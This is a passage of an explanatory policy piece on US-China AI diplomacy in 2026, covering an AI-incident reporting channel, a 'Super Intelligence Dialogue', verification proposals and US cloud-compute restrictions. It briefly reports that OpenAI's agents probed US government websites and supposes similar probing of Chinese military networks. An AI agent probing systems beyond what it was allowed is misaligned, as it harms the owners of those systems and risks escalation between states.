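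The Trump administration has nevertheless begun to talk to China. After Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced on September 25 a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. Fist and colleagues had recommended using the talks to agree on guidelines for automated research and to discuss which verification tools each side would accept. Joint guidelines have a precedent in the voluntary safety commitments that companies from both countries signed in Seoul in 2024, but there is no precedent for the two countries verifying each other's data centers.

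The incident channel could be useful sooner, although it would not slow anyone's research. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had probed US government websites. If American agents did the same to Chinese military networks, Beijing might think a sabotage campaign had begun, and a quick explanation through the channel could prevent retaliation.

Washington restricted foreign cloud computing less than two months after the announcement. The Institute for Progress had favored both the restriction and the talks, reasoning that a longer lead gives the United States more bargaining power. The restriction could persuade China to settle before the gap grows, but it could also convince Chinese leaders that the United States is trying to dominate them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that fear to lead to sabotage.
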